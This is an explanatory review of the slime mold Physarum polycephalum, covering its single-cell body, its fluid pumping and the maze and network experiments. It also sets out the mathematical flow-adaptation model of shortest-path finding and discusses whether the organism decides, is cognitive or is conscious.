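# Is a Maze-Solving Slime Mold Cognitive? Choice, Comparison and Mechanism in Physarum polycephalum

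## The organism and the three questions asked about it

*Physarum polycephalum* is a bright yellow slime mold that lives in damp, dark parts of forests and eats bacteria, yeasts and other small particles. It belongs to the Amoebozoa, the branch of life that also contains the ordinary amoebae, so it is neither a mold nor an animal, though naturalists once took it for a fungus. *The Evolution of Large Organism Size*, a review of how living things transport material through big bodies, dates the origin of the slime mold's group within the Amoebozoa to between 661 and 823 million years ago. *Physarum* has no neurons, and during the stage of life that interests researchers most, the whole organism is one cell.

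In 2000 a group led by Toshiyuki Nakagaki reported that this cell had found the shortest path through a maze, and biologists, physicists and philosophers have since disagreed about how to describe what it does. Many say it makes decisions, some call this cognition, and a few say it is conscious. Whether any of those words fits depends a good deal on how the cell's body works.

### One very large cell

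The life cycle begins with a spore, which releases a microscopic amoeba with a single nucleus. The amoeba crawls, feeds on bacteria and reproduces by dividing. *Physarum polycephalum*, a review of the organism's physics (Le Verge-Serandour and Alim, 2023), explains that when two of these amoebae fuse, the nucleus of the fused cell divides repeatedly but the cell does not. This produces the plasmodium, the feeding stage, which is a single cell with thousands or even millions of nuclei inside one membrane. The nuclei divide roughly every ten hours, all within about five minutes of one another. A plasmodium that dries out or runs short of food can turn into a dormant crust and revive months or years later. A starving plasmodium exposed to light instead turns into fruiting bodies and releases spores.

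A plasmodium can become very large for a cell. In the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) reports that it can cover 900 square centimetres in ideal conditions, the area of a square 30 centimetres on a side. Reid puts its speed at up to 5 centimetres an hour, while Le Verge-Serandour and Alim give 2 to 3.

The cell spreads into a fan-shaped sheet, called the search front, at its leading edge. As the front advances, channels open in the sheet behind it and the thin layer between them disappears, leaving a network of connected tubes. The tubes average about a tenth of a millimetre across. Each has a wall of stiff gel around a core of fluid. The gel and fluid are largely the same material in different states, and one can turn into the other. The protein actin forms a mesh of filaments in the gel and drifts as loose units in the fluid. Slime coats the whole cell, and some of it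 stays behind as a trail wherever the cell has been.

### The pump

The tube walls contract rhythmically using actin and myosin, the proteins that contract human muscle. Until recently, it was unclear how the filaments were arranged in the wall. Earlier electron microscope studies emphasized filaments running along the tube and suggested that the cell takes them apart and rebuilds them in every contraction. Countryman, Geisterfer and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct actin architectures across a giant syncytial cell*, injected a fluorescent label into living plasmodia and saw that the main filaments circle the tube like hoops, shortening and stretching in each cycle without losing their shape or position. The fans have no such hoops. Their actin forms patches and fast-moving clumps, which is consistent with a front that spreads and does little pumping. Researchers still don't know what sets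 the rhythm, and they disagree about whether calcium, which rises and falls with each contraction, promotes the squeezing or inhibits it.

Squeezing a tube pushes fluid along it. This sounds too obvious to need proof, yet for decades experimenters failed to find the expected match between contraction and flow. Alim, Amselem and colleagues (2013), in *Random network peristalsis in Physarum polycephalum organizes fluid flows across an individual*, explained why. If a is the radius of a tube and Q the volume of fluid passing a point each second, then for two points z₀ and z along the tube

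Q(z) = Q(z₀) − 2π ∫ a (∂a/∂t) dz′,

where the integral runs from z₀ to z. The second term is the fluid that this stretch of wall squeezes out as it narrows, or takes up as it widens. The first term is whatever arrives from the rest of the network. A tube can therefore contract while the fluid inside it runs in an unexpected direction, because walls elsewhere are pushing harder, and anyone who compares contraction and flow at a single spot will miss the connection. To test the equation, the team had plasmodia swallow fluorescent beads, filmed the beads moving, and measured the tube radius over the same period. The predicted moments at which the flow reversed agreed well with the observed ones. The predicted speeds came out about ten times too low, probably because the microscope showed the outer radius of the tube, whereas the inner one drives the flow.

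The fluid runs one way, stops, and runs back, a movement biologists call shuttle streaming. A cycle takes around 100 seconds, though it averaged 131 seconds in one plasmodium the team measured, so the direction changes about once a minute. Reid gives a range of one to five minutes, depending on the cell's internal state. The fluid carries nutrients, nuclei and chemical signals through the body at up to about a millimetre a second.

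Alim and colleagues found that the contractions travel as a wave, usually along the plasmodium's longest axis. In plasmodia from 3 to 17 millimetres long, there was always about one wavelength from end to end. A simulation using the tubes of a real network suggests that this pattern helps particles spread. In ten cycles, a cloud of particles spread over more than 15 per cent of the network's length when the tubes contracted as a single wave, compared with about 2 per cent when they contracted in random order.

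The single wave is a simplification. Fleig, Kramar and colleagues, in *Emergence of behaviour in a self-organized living matter network*, broke down recordings of a large plasmodium into 1,500 component patterns and needed, on average, about 70 of them to account for 90 per cent of the activity. Periods when a few large patterns dominated coincided with growth and movement in a definite direction. Many patterns mixed at other times, typically while the cell was switching from one dominant pattern to the next.

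### Food, light and the knife

When the cell touches or detects food, the contractions near the food speed up and the wall there becomes less tense. Fluid then flows into that region and the body follows. The cell's total volume hardly changes over the minutes this takes, so one part can grow only if another shrinks. Fleig and colleagues observed this directly when they put food at one side of a network. The tubes there grew while the old search front on the opposite side shrank.

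Oettmeier and Döbereiner (2019), in *A lumped parameter model of endoplasm flow in Physarum polycephalum explains migration*, explained why softening alone should be enough to move the cell. They modelled small migrating plasmodia as electrical circuits, with narrow channels as resistors and stretchy walls as capacitors. In a symmetrical circuit, the current only flows back and forth. If one wall is softer, which corresponds to a larger capacitor, a net current flows towards it. In the organism, the corresponding flow pushes the soft membrane outwards while the stiffer rear keeps contracting. An experiment in the 2026 preprint *Self-organizing physical and biochemical interactions explain diverse behaviours in Physarum polycephalum* supports the general idea, because disturbing the contractile layer at one spot started directed movement with no food present, so food is only one way to trigger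 the mechanical response.

It is less certain how the signal from food reaches distant tubes. In *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, Kramar and Alim (2021) observed tubes near a food source widen to as much as twice their original diameter. The widening spread at the speed of the flowing fluid. A new pattern of thick and thin tubes was in place after about 15 minutes, and by 45 minutes the plasmodium had changed direction. They concluded that food triggers the release of a softening substance into the fluid. Nobody has identified the substance, but Reid considers calcium and ATP, the molecule that powers the contractions, the likely candidates.

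Light can have the opposite effect, depending on its colour. Hato, Ueda and colleagues (1976), in *Phototaxis in True Slime Mold Physarum polycephalum*, measured the tension in the contracting strands under different wavelengths. Blue and far-red light raised the tension and drove the plasmodium away, while red light attracted it without changing the tension much. Later studies have found conflicting effects for red light, and green light seems to have no effect. Blue light reliably repels the plasmodium, and experimenters use it to make barriers that the cell tends not to cross.

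Cutting a plasmodium into pieces does not kill it. Each piece has its own nuclei, fluid and contractile wall, and according to Reid it organises itself into an independent copy of the parent within minutes. Alim and colleagues trimmed a 17-millimetre network to a medium-sized one and then to one of 3 millimetres, and each time the remaining piece had a single wave fitted to its new length. The wave survived cutting because no single region controlled it. Oettmeier and Döbereiner think information processing has no centre either, and that whatever processing the organism does happens in its shape and in the flows throughout its body. Two plasmodia can also fuse into one, after which their nuclei divide in step. Because plasmodia can split and fuse, slime molds are harder to count than rats, which makes it harder to study what a particular one prefers or feels.

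### Taxis

The simplest behaviour this machinery produces is taxis, movement towards or away from a stimulus along its gradient. Suppose an experimenter puts a plasmodium on a plate of agar jelly with glucose at one edge. The glucose diffuses through the jelly, so its concentration rises towards that edge. The side of the cell facing the glucose meets more of it, contracts faster, softens and receives more fluid, and the plasmodium creeps towards the sugar. Le Verge-Serandour and Alim report that the response appears only above a threshold concentration, and that very strong solutions inhibit movement by drawing water out of the cell. Glucose attracts the plasmodium, but in early experiments sucrose, ordinary table sugar, neither attracted nor repelled it.

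In taxis, each stretch of the cell's wall responds to the conditions around it, and the difference between the two sides produces movement, although no part of the cell measures it. The cell needs no map, no memory of where it has been and no record of the sugar level at its far end. Reid, who argues that the slime mold is cognitive, still regards following a gradient as relatively simple for an organism of this size. Much of the dispute over the more impressive experiments is about whether they show anything more than taxis.

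### Choosing, thinking and feeling

The vocabulary of the subject makes that dispute hard to follow. *Slimy and smart* (2017), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, reported the discovery that a signal released by food strengthens the flow that carries it, under the heading "Without a brain, but smart". Specialists make similar leaps. In three paragraphs, *Slime mold on the rise* (Oettmeier 2020), the editorial to a journal issue on the organism's physics, moves from the maze to decision-making, then to cellular intelligence and cognition, and then to other researchers' proposal that cells have a primitive consciousness. These steps involve at least three separate questions, and evidence about one may be no evidence about the next.

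One question is whether the slime mold chooses by comparing its options. *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision as the selection of one option from a set of alternatives on the basis of internal states and external cues. This report uses the term in much the same way, to mean selecting one of several options on the basis of features the organism can detect. A plasmodium that ends up on the richer of two foods has therefore made a decision, but the definition leaves open how it did so. It might use absolute valuation, in which each food draws in fluid according to its own sugar content, regardless of what else is on the plate, and the richer one wins without any comparison. Or it might use comparative valuation, in which the pull of one food depends on the quality of the other.

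Whether any of this is cognition is a separate question. Reid uses the word to mean detecting, storing and learning from information about the environment. That definition will serve here, although many philosophers and psychologists demand more. Finding an efficient solution is not enough to meet even this modest standard; otherwise a soap film, which settles into the smallest surface its frame allows, would be cognitive too. *Cognition as least action* (2025) uses physics to examine whether there is a genuine "intelligence" behind the slime mold's solutions to spatial problems, but notes that other kinds of physical system show the same network-adapting dynamics.

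Consciousness means having experience, so that there is something it is like to be the organism. Theories disagree widely about what consciousness requires. Skill at solving problems is different from having experience, so measuring that skill does not automatically measure consciousness.

A thermostat shows that the three questions can have different answers. An ordinary thermostat checks one reading against a set temperature. One with sensors in two rooms and a valve can send heat to whichever room is colder. This second device literally compares its options, since what it does for one room depends on the temperature of the other, yet it learns nothing, and few people would call it cognitive, let alone conscious.

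A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* is almost the reverse. It is too small to detect a useful difference in sugar between its two ends, so as it swims it chemically compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, it swims for longer before turning. It detects something, retains a trace of it and acts on the trace, so it meets most of Reid's definition of cognition, though it may not learn. But it compares two moments on one path, and need never compare one food source with another. A chemical trace that lasts a few seconds also gives little reason to think that the bacterium feels anything.

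Rats learn and remember mazes, and most scientists who study animal minds think rats feel pain. But a hungry rat may eat the first acceptable pellet it finds without comparing it with anything. Whether an animal compares its options can vary from one choice to the next, so it doesn't show whether the animal is cognitive or conscious. A slime mold that judged each food on its own merits could still be cognitive, and one that compared foods carefully might have no experience.

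## What happened in the maze experiments

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth's *Intelligence* (2000), a brief communication in *Nature*, made the slime mold famous. The plasmodium occupied every corridor of the maze before the test began, and it solved the maze by withdrawing from most of it rather than by setting off from the entrance and trying one corridor after another until it reached the exit.

### Filling the maze and leaving it

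The maze had a floor of agar jelly and covered about 30 square centimetres, according to BBC News' *When slime is not so thick* (2000). The researchers placed pieces of plasmodium inside, which spread and joined into a single cell that filled the maze, including the dead ends. The team then put ground oat flakes at the two exits.

Nakagaki and Guy (2007), in *Intelligent behaviors of amoeboid movement based on complex dynamics of soft matter*, published photographs of the retreat. Four hours after the food was added, tubes still ran along alternative routes. After eight hours, only one tube remained, on the shortest path. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, describe the same behaviour on open agar, where almost all of a starved plasmodium gathers on the food and only a few tubes remain to connect the masses. They reduce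 the retreat to two rules. Dead-end tubes without food tend to disappear, and so do the longer tubes when several connect the same two foods. According to the original team's follow-up, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), the parts in dead ends shrink first, and then only the shortest of the remaining tubes survives. This is probably because tubes thicken when a lot of fluid flows through them and waste away when little does.

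Unlike a rat, which has to walk down a corridor to find out where it leads, the plasmodium already had tissue in every corridor and touched both foods as soon as they were placed in the maze. All the routes then shrank or thickened at the same time, so it never had to find the exit, remember a wrong turn or choose between left and right.

Reid still counts this as navigation. On this view, a plasmodium that spreads out in search of food is doing something like mapping its surroundings, and its later pruning resembles how autonomous machines plan a path. That fairly describes a plasmodium foraging on an open plate, but it fits the 2000 experiment less well because the researchers distributed the pieces through the maze themselves and so did part of the exploring.

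### How short was the shortest path?

The maze had two separate forks, one in the lower right and one in the left half, with two options at each, so it offered four routes. The layout came from a 1995 paper, co-written by Tóth, on an experiment that used chemical waves to find the best path. Akita, Schenz and colleagues (2017) repeated the slime mold version in Nakagaki's laboratory and examined what "shortest" means in corridors with some width (*Current reinforcement model reproduces center-in-center vein trajectory of Physarum polycephalum*).

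Which route through the maze is shortest depends on how the tube takes its corners. If it turns every corner at a right angle, the two options in the lower right are equally long, but if it cuts the corners, one of them is shorter. In the left half, when the tube cuts corners, the option that was longer becomes the shorter one, by about 2 per cent. Real tubes often followed the inside of a bend and crossed junctions diagonally.

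Akita and colleagues pictured four typical networks, only one of which followed the shortest of the four routes. The team often saw a tube develop along a longer route, and attributed the variation to the wandering of the tubes, the amount of plasmodium at the start and the amount of food. Some of these errors are tiny, since a 2 per cent difference is only 2 millimetres in 10 centimetres, and a slight meander in a tube can easily cancel it out. Still, "finds the shortest path" is too strong as a general description. The plasmodium abandons dead ends and favours short connections, which in a small maze frequently leaves it on the shortest route.

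### "Primitive intelligence"

In a sentence from the *Nature* paper that both BBC News and Reid quote, the three researchers called the process "cellular computation" and wrote that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". They reasoned that the change of shape made foraging more efficient and so improved the organism's chances of survival. Tero and colleagues later explained that gathering on the food gives the cell the largest possible area for absorbing it, and that a short, thick tube offers the least resistance to flow, so the two halves of the body can exchange fluid and chemical signals as well as possible.

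Nakagaki defended the word "intelligence" more fully in a short article for Times Higher Education. Nakagaki takes survival to be the highest purpose of a living thing, and treats a physical process as functional if it contributes to survival. In Nakagaki's example, a cyclist's body solves a hard problem of balance, yet hardly any cyclist could explain how. Nakagaki believes that all living things process information unconsciously in this way, and says that whether single cells are intelligent depends on whether such processing counts as intelligence. This is a low standard, since digestion also serves survival, runs without our awareness and adjusts to what it is given, yet few people would call it intelligent.

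The researchers did not mean that something other than chemistry was at work. In the conference abstract *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada treat the plasmodium as a biochemical reactant spread out in two dimensions, and point out that a purely chemical system may also be able to navigate a maze.

The reception in 2000 was mixed. BBC News suggested that some of the lowliest creatures might be less primitive than people had thought. On the day the paper appeared, NPR (2000) reported that slime mold experts considered the result "far from remarkable". Their view has some support, because a starved plasmodium on a plain sheet of agar also abandons the places without food and leaves a few tubes between the places with it. The maze made this ordinary behaviour look like solving a puzzle. But it was not obvious beforehand that the surviving tube would be a short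 one. In 2008 the work won Nakagaki an Ig Nobel prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. He received a second in 2010, according to Improbable Research, the organisation that runs the prizes.

Retellings tend to describe the experiment as a journey. BBC News wrote of slime "enticed through" the maze by food at the end. Even *Model organism as boundary object* (Dębińska, 2026), a careful study of how scientists and artists use the organism, describes the cell as finding the shortest route of escape, although the cell had nothing to escape from and ended the experiment attached to both exits.

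### A maze with a gradient in it

Adamatzky (2011), in *Slime mould solves maze in one pass ... assisted by gradient of chemo-attractants*, set a task much closer to the popular picture, because this time the plasmodium had to travel through the maze to reach food. The maze was a plastic toy from a supermarket, 7 centimetres across, with agar in its channels. Strawberry-flavoured lip balm on top of the walls discouraged the plasmodium from climbing over them. Adamatzky put a fresh oat flake in the central chamber and a plasmodium in the outermost channel, and left the maze in the dark.

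However, chemicals from the oat flake helped guide the plasmodium. They spread through the agar, and because of the walls, they could reach the plasmodium only along the channels. At any junction, the branch with the shorter route to the food tends to have the higher concentration. A cell that always grows towards the stronger signal will therefore reach the food, and it needs no ability beyond taxis. Adamatzky likewise argues that the cell does not have to explore the routes, because the chemicals have already spread through them.

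All 35 plasmodia reached the food, usually over a couple of days. Reid's review treats it as unsurprising that a cell following such a gradient takes the shortest path, but in Adamatzky's experiments the typical path was almost the shortest, and in some trials the plasmodium took the longest one. *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017), which returns to these experiments, reports that the slime mold found just one of the paths, whereas a computer simulation of the process always found the shortest.

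Timing probably explains the difference. The plasmodium started growing before the chemicals reached it, sending one front clockwise and another anticlockwise. By the time the chemicals reached the outer channel, one front had usually suppressed the other. If the wrong front remained, the plasmodium then followed the gradient from a bad starting position.

How the walls are built matters for the same reason. Some later experimenters laid thin plastic barriers on a continuous sheet of agar, so the food signal passed underneath them. The strongest signal could then lead straight into a wall, and the plasmodium sometimes had to move away from the food to reach it. Reid considers these mazes harder, and researchers have used them to test whether the plasmodium uses its slime trail.

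### A maze with more than 32,000 routes

With only four routes, a tube that survived at random would be the best one a quarter of the time. *Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (Reid and Beekman, 2013) used a much larger maze, based on a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three rods, one disc at a time. Each point in the maze represents an arrangement of the discs, and each line between points represents a legal move. Together, the lines form interlocking loops. The version used in the experiment has more than 32,000 routes from one end to the other, and Reid and Latty (2016) note that only two of them are optimal.

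The plasmodium could solve the maze. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* illustrates one success, in which the cell filled the maze, researchers placed food at both ends, and after 12 hours only the tubes on the shortest path were left. But most of the first solutions that Reid and Beekman recorded were longer than necessary.

They then cut the main connecting path and opened a new one elsewhere. Every plasmodium then built a network that included a shortest path. It reused parts of the old network and rebuilt large sections from scratch. According to Reid, the cells often withdrew from the maze completely and then flowed through it again.

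This looks like learning from experience, and it may involve some use of the past. Reid suggests that the cell's avoidance of its own old slime could have steered it towards better routes the second time. But the second layout may simply have been an easier maze for a plasmodium. The starting conditions also differed, because a cell that flows back into a maze builds its tubes in a different order from one that fills every corridor and then retreats. Testing the second layout on plasmodia that had never been in the first would help to separate these explanations.

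Reid and Beekman drew a different lesson by comparing the slime mold with ants. Ant colonies had solved the same maze by laying scent trails, which attract more ants that lay more scent. They proposed that such feedback is stronger in ants than in the slime mold. Ants would then settle on the shortest path more accurately, while the slime mold would be less tied to its earlier network when the maze changed. If so, the slime mold's poor first solutions and good second ones may both come from weak feedback.

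### A path bent by light

In the mazes, the best path was the shortest. In *Minimum-Risk Path Finding by an Adaptive Amoebal Network*, Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) set up a case where it was not. They let a plasmodium fill a 1-by-2-centimetre rectangle of agar, put food at two opposite corners, and then shone white light, which the cell avoids, on part of the rectangle. Several thick tubes formed between the two pieces of food, and eventually one main tube remained.

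When the rectangle was entirely dark or entirely lit, the tube ran roughly straight from corner to corner. When only part was lit, the tube bent at the edge of the light, taking a shorter path through the lit area and a longer one through the dark, which increased its total length. The team tested five brightnesses from 15,000 to 95,000 lux, the highest comparable to direct sunlight, with about ten trials at each. Brighter light moved the bend further and shortened the lit stretch. Individual tubes varied a good deal, and only their average path formed two straight lines meeting at the boundary.

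To predict where the bend should fall, the researchers needed to know how bad the light was for the cell. They let other plasmodia stretch along a narrow channel and lit the rear of each one. The rear thinned faster under the light as its contents moved forward, and the front advanced faster. Either change, expressed as a ratio to the rate in the dark, gives a number ρ for the relative risk. The best path is then the one that minimises

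L(dark) + ρ L(lit),

where the two L's are the lengths of tube in each region. At 95,000 lux ρ came out at 2.14 from the thinning and 1.62 from the speed, so on the first measure a millimetre of lit tube costs as much as 2.14 millimetres of dark tube. At 15,000 lux the two figures were 1.14 and 1.03, which leaves little reason to bend at all. The predicted paths agreed well with the real ones in strong light and less well in weak light. Light rays bend by a similar rule when they pass from air into water.

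The team defined "risk" by how quickly the cell leaves the light, so the experiment links the tube's shape to the strength of the retreat. It doesn't establish that the tube minimises actual damage, although light does make the cell produce harmful forms of oxygen.

The result also bears on whether the slime mold compares its options. Uniform light had no significant effect on the path, so the path depended on the ratio between the two regions, and Reid describes the cell as computing that ratio. But Nakagaki and colleagues reproduced the bend in a simulation in which each tube thickens with its own flow and thins at a rate set only by its own lighting. The ratio determines the path because the tubes share a fixed supply of fluid, so no part of the cell has to calculate it.

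### Who sets the problem

The best-known follow-up to the maze experiment used many food sources at once. In 2010 Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues arranged oat flakes like the cities around Tokyo, and the plasmodium connected them in a network that Science News (2010) called strikingly similar to the region's railways. Reid reports that after about 26 hours the networks were comparable to the real one in cost, efficiency and resistance to broken links. According to the researchers, quoted in Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*, the cell did this without "centralized control or explicit global information".

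In each of these experiments, people chose where to put the food and barriers and which features of the result to measure. The plasmodium did not set out to solve a maze or design a railway. In Toulouse in 2024, Dębińska observed a team extracting networks from 700 dishes in the hope of improving internet infrastructure. The researchers had agreed in advance on what was relevant, and when a plasmodium left its dish and crawled over the incubator walls, they excluded it from the analysis.

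The choice of measure can even make sensible behaviour look like failure. A single tube uses the least material to connect two foods, but one break cuts the cell in half. Nakagaki and Guy point out that a good network must be short and also stay connected after accidents. A plasmodium that keeps a spare tube may therefore be better off, even though it does badly by the standard of the maze.

These experiments also lack a basic test of learning. Psychologists who put animals in mazes are nearly always studying learning, so they run the same rat through the same maze repeatedly and see whether it makes fewer mistakes. Reid, reviewing the slime mold work in 2023, observes that nobody had given an individual plasmodium the same maze twice. The Towers of Hanoi study comes closest, but the maze changed between the two attempts. A proper test would return a plasmodium to an identical maze on clean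 agar, without its old slime or tubes in place, and compare its second attempt with the first attempt of a plasmodium new to the maze.

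## How fluid flow picks out the shortest path

Tero and colleagues showed in 2007 that two rules are enough to make a network in a maze shrink to a short tube. Fluid passes more easily through short, wide tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid grow wider. For a maze with only two routes, a few lines of algebra prove that only the shorter one remains. Much of the later theory of slime mold networks starts from the 2007 equations.

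### The maze as a set of pipes

The model represents the plasmodium as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each line is a tube, and each point is a junction, a dead end or a food source. A tube has a fixed length L and a conductivity D, which measures how easily fluid moves through it. For smooth flow in a round pipe, D = πa⁴/8κ, where a is the pipe's radius and κ is the fluid's viscosity. Doubling a tube's radius therefore multiplies its conductivity by sixteen.

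If p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the two ends of a tube, the flow through it is

Q = (D/L)(p₁ − p₂).

Fluid cannot pile up at a junction, so as much must leave as arrives, except at the two food sources. One source pushes a fixed amount of fluid, set to 1 for convenience, into the network, and the other takes the same amount out. These conditions determine the flow in every tube once the lengths and conductivities are known. The same equations describe an electrical circuit in which voltage takes the place of pressure and L/D is the resistance.

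Each tube then adjusts to its flow according to

dD/dt = |Q|^μ − D.

The last term makes every tube shrink in proportion to its conductivity. The term before it makes each tube grow with the flow through it, and the bars around Q mean the direction of flow makes no difference. The exponent μ sets how sharply growth responds to flow. If the flow doubles, growth doubles when μ is 1 and quadruples when μ is 2. One unit of time is how long an unused tube takes to lose about 63 per cent of its conductivity. A computer can run the model by calculating the flows, changing the conductivities slightly, and repeating.

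Dead ends disappear first. A dead end has no outlet, so no fluid flows through it and the tube decays. In simulations of the 2000 maze, all the dead ends had disappeared by about time 5, whatever the value of μ. Tero and colleagues also tested this with a real plasmodium arranged in a T, with food at two of the three ends, and the branch without food quickly vanished.

The reason flow should widen a tube is less clear. Tero and colleagues suggested that the moving fluid drags on the wall and stretches it, lining up the actin and myosin fibres just as stretching a sheet of vinyl lines up its molecules. That explanation doesn't fit well with the actin in the wall forming hoops around the tube, because drag should line fibres up along it. The experimental evidence for the widening was also only qualitative, so the team had considerable freedom in choosing the growth rule.

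The model also simplifies the pumping. One food is always the source, so the fluid never reverses. This probably matters little, because tubes adapt slowly enough to average over many reversals. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* (Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki, 2017) puts the adaptation time at 10 to 20 minutes, and Tero and colleagues got essentially the same results when they made the flow oscillate. A more serious simplification is that only the parts of the body on the food pump, while the tubes are passive pipes. Taken literally, the equations imply that a plasmodium without food has no flow and should lose all its tubes, yet foraging plasmodia keep theirs. The model therefore suits the late stage of the maze experiment, when nearly all of the body sits on the two foods, much better than it suits a plasmodium exploring an empty plate.

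### A ring with two arms

The simplest maze with a choice of routes is a ring. Tero and colleagues prepared a ring-shaped tube with food at two points, leaving arms of 13 and 42 millimetres between them. The longer arm disappeared and the shorter one survived.

If the two arms start with equal conductivity, the flow in each is inversely proportional to its length, because they connect the same two points and so have the same pressure difference between their ends. The short arm then gets 42/(13 + 42) of the total flow, or about 76 per cent, and the long arm gets the other 24 per cent.

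If both conductivities start at 0.5 and μ is 1, the short arm's conductivity initially rises at a rate of 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26, and the long arm's falls at the same rate. When they reach 0.7 and 0.3, the short arm carries 88 per cent of the flow, so it widens further and the long arm receives less and less.

The short arm wins even if it starts with less flow. Suppose the long arm starts with nine times the conductivity, 0.9 against 0.1. The short arm then carries only 26 per cent of the flow, but it grows because 0.26 is more than 0.1, and the long arm shrinks because 0.74 is less than 0.9. When μ equals 1, whether a tube grows or shrinks depends on the ratio of its flow to its conductivity, which is always higher in the shorter arm.

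### Why the short arm must win

A proof takes only a few steps. Call the short arm a and the long arm b, and let P be the pressure difference between the foods. Then

dD_a/dt = D_a P/L_a − D_a.

Dividing by D_a and multiplying by L_a gives

L_a d(ln D_a)/dt = P − L_a,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The long arm obeys the same equation with b in place of a. P changes all the time in a complicated way, but it is the same for both arms, so it disappears when one equation is subtracted from the other:

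d/dt (L_a ln D_a − L_b ln D_b) = L_b − L_a.

The right-hand side is a positive constant, 29 for the ring in the experiment, so the quantity in brackets rises forever at a steady rate. Adding the two growth equations shows that D_a + D_b changes at the rate 1 − (D_a + D_b), so the total settles at 1. D_a is therefore bounded, and the bracketed quantity can keep rising only if ln D_b falls without limit, which means D_b shrinks to zero. The short arm ends up with all the flow and a conductivity of 1, whatever the starting widths, provided neither is zero.

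Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma set out this argument in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011), crediting it to the mathematicians Miyaji and Ohnishi. Miyaji and Ohnishi had argued that the model finds the shortest path in networks that can be drawn flat without crossing lines, if both foods lie on the edge of the same region. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that it does so in every network when μ is 1. If one path is shortest, all the flow ends up on it, and if several tie, only tubes on those paths remain.

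Their proof uses a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing. Its main part is the sum of each tube's length times its conductivity, divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. They found this quantity through computer experiments and guesswork, guided by the case of parallel tubes. The network needs no central control, since each tube responds only to its own flow and the pressure at each junction depends only on the neighbouring junctions.

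The equations also predict that once the short arm carries nearly all the flow, the long arm's conductivity decays at the rate 1 − L_a/L_b. For the 13- and 42-millimetre arms this is 0.69, not much slower than the rate of 1 for a dead end. If one route is only 2 per cent longer than the other, as at one fork of the 2000 maze, the rate is about 0.02, fifty times slower than for a dead end. A plasmodium might run out of food, or the experiment might end, well before the longer tube disappeared.

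### Stronger and weaker feedback

If μ is 1, the model always finds the shortest path eventually, but the real organism does not always do so. Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues (2008), in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network*, note that the plasmodium sometimes makes mistakes, for example when two tubes join the same pair of junctions. In some of these failures, competition between paths of similar length may not have finished. Another possibility is that tube growth is not proportional to flow.

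When μ is above 1, a tube carrying more flow gains disproportionately, so the longer route can survive if its conductivity starts high enough. Tero and colleagues showed that the surviving arm is the one with the larger starting value of D^(μ−1)/L^μ. For μ = 2, the 42-millimetre arm survives if its conductivity starts at more than 10.4 times the short arm's. Because conductivity depends so strongly on radius, the long tube needs to be only about 1.8 times as wide. If the two lengths differ by 2 per cent, the longer route can survive with a tube that starts out just 1 per cent wider. Natural variation between tubes could easily be larger than that.

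Their simulations of the whole maze behaved in the same way. The longer option was 7.0 per cent longer than the shorter one at the first fork and 4.6 per cent longer at the second. With μ = 1.2 and nearly uniform starting tubes, the shortest path survived. When the shorter option at the second fork started out thinner, the longer one survived instead. Raising μ to 2 sped up the result but narrowed the range of starting conditions that led to the shortest path.

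With μ below 1, every connecting route survives. The shorter arm still carries more, so at μ = 0.5 the ring settles with about 91 per cent of its flow in the short arm and 9 per cent in the long one, wherever it starts. Arms of equal length also behave differently in each case:

| Exponent | Arms of different length | Arms of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| μ below 1 | Both survive, and the shorter carries more | The arms become equally wide |
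| μ equal to 1 | The shorter always survives | The starting ratio of conductivities persists |
| μ above 1 | One survives, sometimes the longer | The wider one at the start survives |

Tero and colleagues thought it would be more realistic for tube growth to level off at high flow, because real tubes have a maximum diameter. Under this rule, a strong total flow can support several routes at once. When they raised the flow in the simulated maze, alternative routes first survived together at the fork where their lengths were more similar, and then at both forks. This matches the observation that a plasmodium keeps more tubes when it gets less food, since less of its body gathers on the food and more remains to pump fluid between the two sites. A simple race to the shortest path would not explain this. The proof by Bonifaci and colleagues does not cover the levelling-off rule, which they list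 as an open problem.

Random variation can also change the result. Meyer and colleagues modeled two tubes of equal length under flashing lights of equal brightness, with one tube in the dark more of the time. In the model, light makes a tube shrink faster, so the darker route is the better one. Without noise, the equations fail to select the darker route correctly, but moderate noise lets the network respond to the average lighting over time. Experiments would have to show whether real plasmodia benefit from noise in this way.

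### What the tubes cost

The growth rule describes how a short tube can take over, but does not say what the plasmodium gains from it. In *Cognition as least action*, Ricard Solé and Jordi Pla-Mauri approach this through energy. The plasmodium spends energy on pushing fluid against friction, and also on maintaining the tubes. Wider tubes reduce the first cost and increase the second. For the ring, they write the total as

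F = I²/(D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b) + c(L_a D_a + L_b D_b),

where I is the total flow and c sets the price of upkeep.

The energy needed for pumping depends only on the sum D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b, which measures how easily fluid can cross the ring by both arms together. To add one unit to this sum, an arm of length L must gain L units of conductivity and maintain them along its whole length, so its upkeep rises by cL². The long arm therefore needs 42²/13², or about 10.4, times as much upkeep as the short arm to provide the same ease of flow. The plasmodium could replace any conductivity in the long arm with a smaller amount in the short arm, which would reduce upkeep without increasing the pumping energy. The total of pumping energy and upkeep is therefore lowest when the long arm is gone. The best conductivity for the remaining arm is then I/√c, which gives a total of 2I√c L_a. This total is proportional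 to length, so the single tube with the lowest total lies on the shortest route.

The "least action" in the title is a principle physicists use to derive a system's behaviour from a quantity that the system minimises or, more generally, holds stationary. Solé and Pla-Mauri apply it in the strict sense only to the fluid. With the tubes held fixed, the fluid divides among them so that friction wastes as little energy as possible. To explain the slower change in the tubes, they also assume that the network always changes in a way that lowers its total cost. This assumption matters because a network can have a state of lowest total cost without reaching it. Under the 2007 growth rule with μ = 2, a ring that started with a much wider long arm would keep that arm, even though the total cost of a single tube of that length is more than three times that of the short one.

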